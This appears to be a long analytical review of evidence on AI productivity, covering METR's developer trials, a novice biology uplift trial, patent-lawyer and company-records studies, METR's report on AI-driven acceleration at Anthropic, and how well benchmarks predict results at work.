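Withholding tasks has the same effect. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a saving of 90%. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 90% on one and 5% on each of the others. The average saving is 13.5%, but if the developer withholds the task with the 90% saving, METR measures 5%.

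METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. This assumes that the developers who refused to take part would have saved more than the others. They expected large savings, but developers' expectations in the first trial were badly wrong, which gives some reason to question the assumption. If the two who refused really save 10% like everyone else, their absence does not lower the estimate.

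The follow-up data allow a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and separated out the tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. The time saving was 12% on those tasks, 5% on the rest and 6% overall. Developers' expectations therefore seem to have had some connection with real savings, which supports METR's view. The evidence is weak, though, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that gave a large difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty of that difference. TFD also adjusted roughly for missing people and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, and got a saving of 20%.

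Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. For example, a developer might spend 20 minutes instructing and checking an agent, which then runs for 40 minutes while she works on something else. If the job would have taken her 45 minutes by hand, AI has cut her working time by more than half, but the job has taken a third longer from start to finish.

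METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. The estimates alone do not establish this, because both groups' intervals include zero. METR also relied on conversations with participants, and the change since the first trial is some further evidence. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter at a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. But the comparison between early and late 2025 is not randomised, so better tools, the smaller group of developers or a different choice of tasks could explain the shift.

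Each way of repairing the design has a drawback. METR could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding any, but the work would be less realistic than work on their own projects. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but more people would refuse to take part. METR has also tried estimating time savings without a comparison group. METR (2026) calculated from seven employees' coding transcripts that their AI-assisted tasks went 1.5 to 13 times faster, but it treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

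### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Refusal was not a problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of AI's effect on laboratory skills. The researchers recruited the opposite kind of participant, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. AI models do well on written biology tests, and governments and AI companies worry that the models could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. The researchers wanted to know whether models that do well on these tests also help novices succeed at laboratory work.

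Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves. The researchers randomly split them into a group of 76 who could use the internet without AI and a group of 77 who could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

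The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The rate ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Nine successes in total are too few to show that AI gave the novices no uplift. The interval includes both a fall to a quarter of the success rate without AI and a rise to more than two and a half times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. By their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

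Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which was just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because AI could have affected who kept attending after the random assignment. Participants with AI also got further through each task, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 recorded stages.

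To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect). If 30% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, this implies that about 43% would succeed with it, but anything from 22% to 79% is plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a confirmed benefit. The interval's upper limit still makes a very large average effect unlikely for these people and models.

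The result cannot be applied to the models of 2026. Participants began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, a weakness that newer models may not share. The novices also had limited skill in using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. More experienced users might have got more out of the same models. The trial also left out obstacles that would make a real attempt harder, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

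As in METR's first trial, people who had no measurements were too optimistic about AI. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Trials in ordinary workplaces

A trial with patent lawyers had a clearer positive result. The lawyers worked for three months with or without an AI drafting tool, as the economist David Autor and Google's Tanya Rodchenko describe in *Does better work always mean better workers?* (Google Research, October 2026). According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the design included drafting parts of patents and criticising existing drafts, and the graders did not know which lawyers had used AI.

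Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a trial of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. Access to AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would lift a draft from the middle of the group without AI to about the 65th percentile. It is not a 38% improvement, and it does not show whether the lawyers saved time.

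Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full programme. If lawyers in the AI group who got little from the tool were more likely to drop out, the result overstates the benefit. Google funded the trial and built the tool, and the firms already did patent work for Google. The tool was made for this kind of drafting, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot.

The lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI at the end of the trial. Those with at least seven years' experience did better if they had spent the three months working with AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their scores became more spread out. A lawyer's results with AI are therefore a poor guide to what the lawyer has learned. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, found a similar gap when they gave consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks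 outside their expertise. The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than colleagues without it, but lower than data scientists. They were no better at answering technical questions when they could no longer use ChatGPT.

A much larger trial with programmers seems to contradict METR's. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26% among 4,867 developers. Although the journal article is recent, the trial used older tools that suggested code completions, which Becker and colleagues class as weaker than GPT-4. If the tasks stayed the same size and people worked the same hours, 26% more tasks would mean 21% less time on each, whereas METR found 19% more.

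| Trial | People | Work | Tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | Tasks in their own large projects | Mostly Cursor with early-2025 models | 19% more time per task |
| Three-company trial reported by Exame | 4,867 developers | Everyday company programming | Early code-completion assistant | 26% more tasks completed |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Practical laboratory work | Mid-2025 chat models | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI |
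| Google Research | 133 patent lawyers | Drafting patents | Google's drafting tool | Quality up by 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days |

These results differ in people, tasks, tools and outcome all at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Comparisons within a single trial are more informative. In the three-company trial, less experienced developers gained the most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises that trial as showing little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their code well. METR's developers were also senior and knew their code well, and they did worse with AI on the tasks they knew best. The two trials agree on this point, although the average effect was positive in one and negative in the other. The larger, three-company trial counted completed tasks, while METR timed tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

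The other two trials don't fit the rule that AI helps beginners most. The biology novices had the most to learn and showed no clear gain on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues suggest that they lacked the knowledge to notice when the AI was wrong or to ask a good follow-up question, and some of the skills they needed were easier to learn from a video than from text. The experienced patent lawyers learned more from working with AI than the less experienced ones did. Beginners probably gain most where the AI is usually right and its mistakes are easy to spot, as they often are when a program suggests the next few lines of code. Employers applying these results should therefore ask how often the AI is right on their kind of work and whether the people using it could tell.

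## What records of AI use in companies show

METR's follow-up trial ran into trouble because developers refused to work without AI. A company's ordinary records avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI for the research. They show which current tools each person used in their normal job and what they produced, often for hundreds of people over several years.

The records lack a randomly chosen comparison group. Developers who adopt AI early may already be the most productive, and a company that buys AI tools often changes its targets and working methods around the same time. Researchers have to build a comparison from whatever differences the records contain.

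The answer also depends on what they count.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without any gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines or saved edits | AI writes longer code for the same job |
| Changes merged | Changes that a team accepts into its product | Reviewers become less strict |
| Products released | New programs or versions | Nobody wants them |
| Products used | Downloads or active users | Users try a product once and drop it |
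| Profit | Revenue minus costs | Prices rise for unrelated reasons |

Measures lower in the table are closer to what a company wants, but AI's effect on them is harder to isolate. Profit also depends on competitors, prices and demand, whereas few things other than AI could triple the code one person writes in a month.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company tracked progress by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

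The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes during that time.

To account for some of those other changes, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 40 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 25. Her output doubled and theirs grew by a quarter, so the estimate is that AI multiplied her output by 2/1.25, or 1.6.

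This works only if, without AI, her output would have grown like theirs. Developers' output was flat before they took up AI, which supports this. The assumption could still fail if developers tended to start using AI in the month they joined a busier project.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against January to April 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after taking up AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
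| The same, allowing for anything that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Average effect since taking up AI, using only colleagues who had not yet done so as the comparison | 1.14 or 1.18 times, depending on the method |

He and colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest estimates come from methods designed for people who start at different times, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. In their main estimate, starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more.

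That second part of the gain is less certain. Developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may explain heavy use rather than result from it. Better models could also explain some of the growth. He and his colleagues tried to isolate the effect of three model releases, but a fictitious release dated August 2025 seemed to raise output as much as the real ones. They consider the evidence that AI raised output strong, but the size of the effect uncertain.

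They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The study compares each engineer's output across different weeks, so differences between engineers don't explain the increase. But engineers have more reason to use AI in weeks when they have more coding to do, so part of the 40% may reflect workload.

#### Why the estimate is an upper bound

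He and colleagues say their results are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average, because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new projects and was publicly committed to the target. This is a judgement about the setting, so it doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

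A public target gives people a motive to inflate the number of pull requests, for example by splitting one change into several. That does not seem to have happened, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Still, longer changes aren't necessarily better, and the records can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code.

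#### What happened to review

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same. These figures are weaker evidence that quality held up than they normally would be, because the review process had changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

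Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many now went without human review. The share with written comments from human reviewers also fell from 39% to 21%. Unnoticed faults don't lead to reversals, so these records can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

Comparisons between AI-written and other changes need care because different people may have written them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

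### From code to downloads

An employer also has to ask whether the extra changes are worth their cost. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. For 500 developers, $856 a month comes to about $5.1 million a year. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether extra sales or lower costs made up for that spending.

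A study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

If both percentages applied to the same developers, activity would be 2.8 times its old level and releases 1.3 times, so each release would involve more than twice as much activity. Some of the extra activity could be real improvement, such as more features or better testing in each release. It could also be code for projects that nobody finishes, or work waiting for review, as at He and colleagues' company. Timing may also contribute, because developers often try new tools at the start of a project, when there is a lot of code to write and nothing to release.

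The 180% is the largest effect, so comparing it with the 30% may exaggerate the usual gap. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. People have limited time for new software, so if every developer releases more, good products can end up competing for the same users. New products may take months to find an audience, and programs that a company writes for its own staff may never appear in public download counts. The lack of additional downloads is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI has already produced a boom in software that the public wants, but it provides little evidence about tools for use inside companies.

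### What AI companies' own figures count

AI companies publish figures on their own use of AI, but these don't measure speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That doesn't mean its staff work five times as fast, even though they write less than a fifth of the code.

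The share of code Claude writes does not show how much a team's output has changed. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If its engineers now write 20 lines and Claude writes 80, output is unchanged. If the engineers still write 100 and Claude adds 400, output has risen fivefold. Claude's share is 80% in both cases. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored reached about 90%, but the study's main estimate of the gain in output was only 1.46 times.

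Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes up 30% of the week and AI does 80% of it instantly, the week's work takes 76% as long as before. The engineer is then about 1.3 times as fast, before counting the time needed to check the AI's code.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research and development (not just coding) AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision.

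Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. As in other tests with AI graders, people would have to rate a sample of the same work to find out whether the models' ratings are too high. A change of rating model between February and August could also have affected the trend.

The index is useful for judging how far Anthropic has handed over direction of its research to AI, but even accurate ratings would not measure how much AI speeds up that research. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without finishing it any sooner than people would have, or make researchers much faster by helping with their experiments while leading none of the work.

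### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up itself. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes the report at length, the researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of code changes and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

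The report contains several numbers that measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | How fast scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown since October 2025, compared with before | Benchmark results, including unreleased models |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | How fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's judgement of all the evidence |
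| About 80% | The share of the current acceleration that comes from using AI | METR's judgement, with a lot of uncertainty |
| About 12 times | How much more productive employees say the best internal model makes them | Informal polls on Slack |

#### The 1.9-fold increase

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates the 1.9 with a made-up example in which scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, so the pace has doubled. He notes that this doesn't show how much time any team has saved or when the next model will appear. He also reports that when METR changes its method, the estimate varies by more than the interval suggests.

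The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi accepts that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

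Including unreleased models is reasonable for a claim about what happens inside Anthropic, but the dates have to be comparable. For example, if the company finishes each model three months before releasing it, and researchers date an old model by its release and a new one by its completion, a 15-month gap can look like 12 months. That makes the pace seem a quarter faster than it was.

The earlier pace affects the result as much as the recent one. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR used, the increase falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

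The choice of benchmarks also matters for Anthropic's index, as it does for Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale.

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which AP describes as ones that a program or a language model can grade. The acceleration might not extend to messier work. METR may also have underestimated future progress, since automating more research tasks could speed it up further.

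#### Why METR discounts the staff polls

In polls, Anthropic employees put their gain from AI at around 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and a gain for individual employees is not the same as a gain for the company.

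A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose half of the time needed for an advance goes on work by researchers and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the total speed-up is:

1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

Even if the answers of 12 were accurate, the pace could then be less than twice as fast. But the answers may well be inaccurate. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in a risk report. It cited the survey's sample size and wording, and its own earlier research showing that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions.

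#### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. That figure is a claim about how fast Anthropic would have moved without using Claude, and it can't be compared with a real version of the company that doesn't use it.

METR therefore had to rely on indirect evidence. It is confident that growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not speed up enough to cause the acceleration, though compute may still have contributed to progress at its usual rate. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Employees described AI mainly as an assistant that had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

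This rules out one alternative and makes a large role for AI plausible, but other explanations remain, such as better data or a change in research methods. METR thinks causes other than AI's help with research probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. As a precedent, Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models.

In METR's favour, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to models and free tokens. Its researchers still disagreed among themselves about the evidence.

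#### What the redactions hide

Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, especially for the 80% figure.

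ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions and says AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though it is "hard to say exactly how much".

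As far as outsiders can tell, the redactions do not consistently make Anthropic look faster or slower. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Whether other inputs explain the rise

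The economists Imas and Garicano, whose work Naam cites, attribute much of the recent acceleration in AI to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Progress can speed up when companies increase their research staff, experiments and data faster than before, even if each researcher is no more productive.

METR's finding about training compute is only a partial answer to this argument, because training compute is one input and METR looked at one company. Anthropic's spending on staff, data or computing power for experiments could have grown faster while its training compute kept growing at the same rate. Imas and Garicano's explanation doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI at a company that uses it as heavily as Anthropic does.

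Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify the same spending. Suppose a company's pace of progress doubles, with half of the increase coming from new staff and better data and half from AI agents that are expensive to run. An economist who counts the agents' running costs as an input could attribute the whole increase to inputs, while METR would attribute half of it to AI.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need data on each input's growth over time and an estimate of how much it contributes to progress. METR saw some of that data at Anthropic, but the public version of its report leaves out most of it. A slowdown in spending would also help if other inputs grew more slowly while companies kept using more capable AI in their research. Progress at the new pace would then favour METR's explanation, while a fall back towards the old pace would favour Imas and Garicano's.

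## Whether test results predict results at work

Most people who read a test score have no access to a company's internal data. When one model scores higher than another, they want to know whether it will get more done in their own work. That depends on the test's predictive validity, or how well its scores forecast results at work.

### What would show a link

The most direct evidence would come from measuring the same systems both on a test and at work. Suppose a software company has 20 AI systems and knows how each one scores on a benchmark with the tools and budget its staff will use. The company assigns every incoming task to one of the systems at random, and engineers who don't know which system did the work decide whether to use it. Researchers then fit a line to the results:

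work success rate = a + b × test score

If a is 0 and b is 1, readers can use the test score itself as the forecast. With other values, the line is still useful if it fits well. In the earlier example, three models repaired 70%, 80% and 90% of public bugs but only 20%, 25% and 30% of a company's own. The line through those results has an a of −15 percentage points and a b of 0.5, which gives a forecast of 27.5% of the company's bugs for a model that repairs 85% of the public ones. The company can properly check the line only by trying new systems that were not used to fit it.

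If jobs aren't randomly assigned to models, staff might give the hardest ones to the best model, which could then have the lowest success rate. The study also needs enough systems. A correlation of 0.6 across five systems has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be negative or nearly perfect. With 20 systems, the interval would narrow to between 0.21 and 0.82. The systems should be of similar age too, because differences in release date alone can create a correlation.

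Evidence on whether AI systems' test results predict their results at work is scarce. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) still lists a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities among the organisation's goals. The closest comparisons either cover very few systems or record results at work without corresponding test scores.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

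For its first attempt, METR ran an AI agent on 18 software tasks from its 2025 trial of experienced developers and had its own staff review the code. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed the manual review. With only one model and 18 tasks, the study could not show whether models that do better on the tests also do better in review.

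A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

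Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human code as well. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded the patches than when the automatic tests did.

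The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. For the model in the example, the adjusted score could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Without any adjustment, the average gap is wider, at 35 points, so the finding that the tests pass too many patches doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported bug. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were again about half those from the automatic tests, so small objections to style can't explain the whole gap.

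METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts. These horizons are based on SWE-bench's rough estimates of how long each problem takes, so they are not comparable with those on METR's main chart.

| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
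| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last, probably because its code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.46, but with only five models, a correlation that high often arises by chance. Part of the correlation also comes from METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

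METR checked that assumption on patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. METR did not choose the problems at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The result may therefore be consistent with an audit in which OpenAI judged at least 16% of the benchmark's problems faulty, mostly because their tests reject correct solutions.

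The study is weaker evidence about progress over time. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR kept only models that were the best when released, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% would fix 60% of bugs to a maintainer's satisfaction, but they don't justify halving a 2026 model's score to estimate how many it would.

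### Records from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published success rates for requests that its own research staff gave to coding agents. The first set appeared in September 2026 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

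| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

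In the September data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the September and November rates are not directly comparable.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He then uses the models' scores on a capability index to infer that these 80% time horizons should be roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

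Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is also cautious. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. This doesn't confirm the 9-minute figure, because a company's research can fail to speed up for many reasons besides agents' success rates.

### How well Naam's comparison holds up

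Naam inferred both long horizons, which METR did not measure, from a rule of thumb that five more points on Epoch AI's index go with a doubling of the 80% horizon. He puts METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, so both inferred horizons extend the rule beyond that model. If the rule fails there, some of the gap comes from the extrapolation.

The two sides may also count human time differently. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few of METR's own problems. OpenAI estimated human times instead of measuring them, and its September report does not state whose speed it assumed. If the estimates assume an OpenAI researcher who knows the system, a 16-minute task might take a METR contractor hours. The table shows how much of Naam's gaps would remain after corrections within that 5-to-18-fold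 range.

| Company | Naam's gap | Contractors 5 times slower | 10 times slower | 18 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 times | 6.6 times | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Google | 41 times | 8.2 times | 4.1 times | 2.3 times |

Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold, which is why he considers 33-fold and 41-fold gaps so serious. A threefold or fourfold gap would still matter to a manager, but it would be a much smaller error for a forecast, since METR's time horizons have often doubled twice within a year.

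Unclear requests could account for a good part of the rest. Staff sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or impossible, and tools fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose no agent could complete 15% of the requests as written. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others. With the slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples of METR's curve, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about five, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the share of requests that no agent could complete.

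Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests, and says the uncertainty hardly affects his overall conclusions. The adjustment makes sense for comparing models' abilities, because METR tries to keep such requests out of its tests. But a manager who wants to know how often delegation will work should count them, because staff will keep making them.

The 80% threshold also matters to Naam's claim that the gap is growing. METR's formula can convert OpenAI's two success rates for each month into rough time horizons, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two bands of task length.

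| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, which fits Naam's argument. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The October 80% figure matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because his includes the upward adjustment. The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If agents had succeeded on 44% or 48% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 9 or 26 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have stayed between 1.8 and 2.6 hours. A fit that included results on shorter tasks would be more stable.

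All these growth rates depend on which tasks staff chose to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in delegation. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring jobs and 25% for jobs writing code for running models. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the requests to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents. Harder requests could also hide an improvement in the model, and OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time.

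The classifier adds another uncertainty because OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 13 of every 100 tasks were unclear and agents succeeded on 46% of the others, the success rate for all 100 could be from 40% to 53%.

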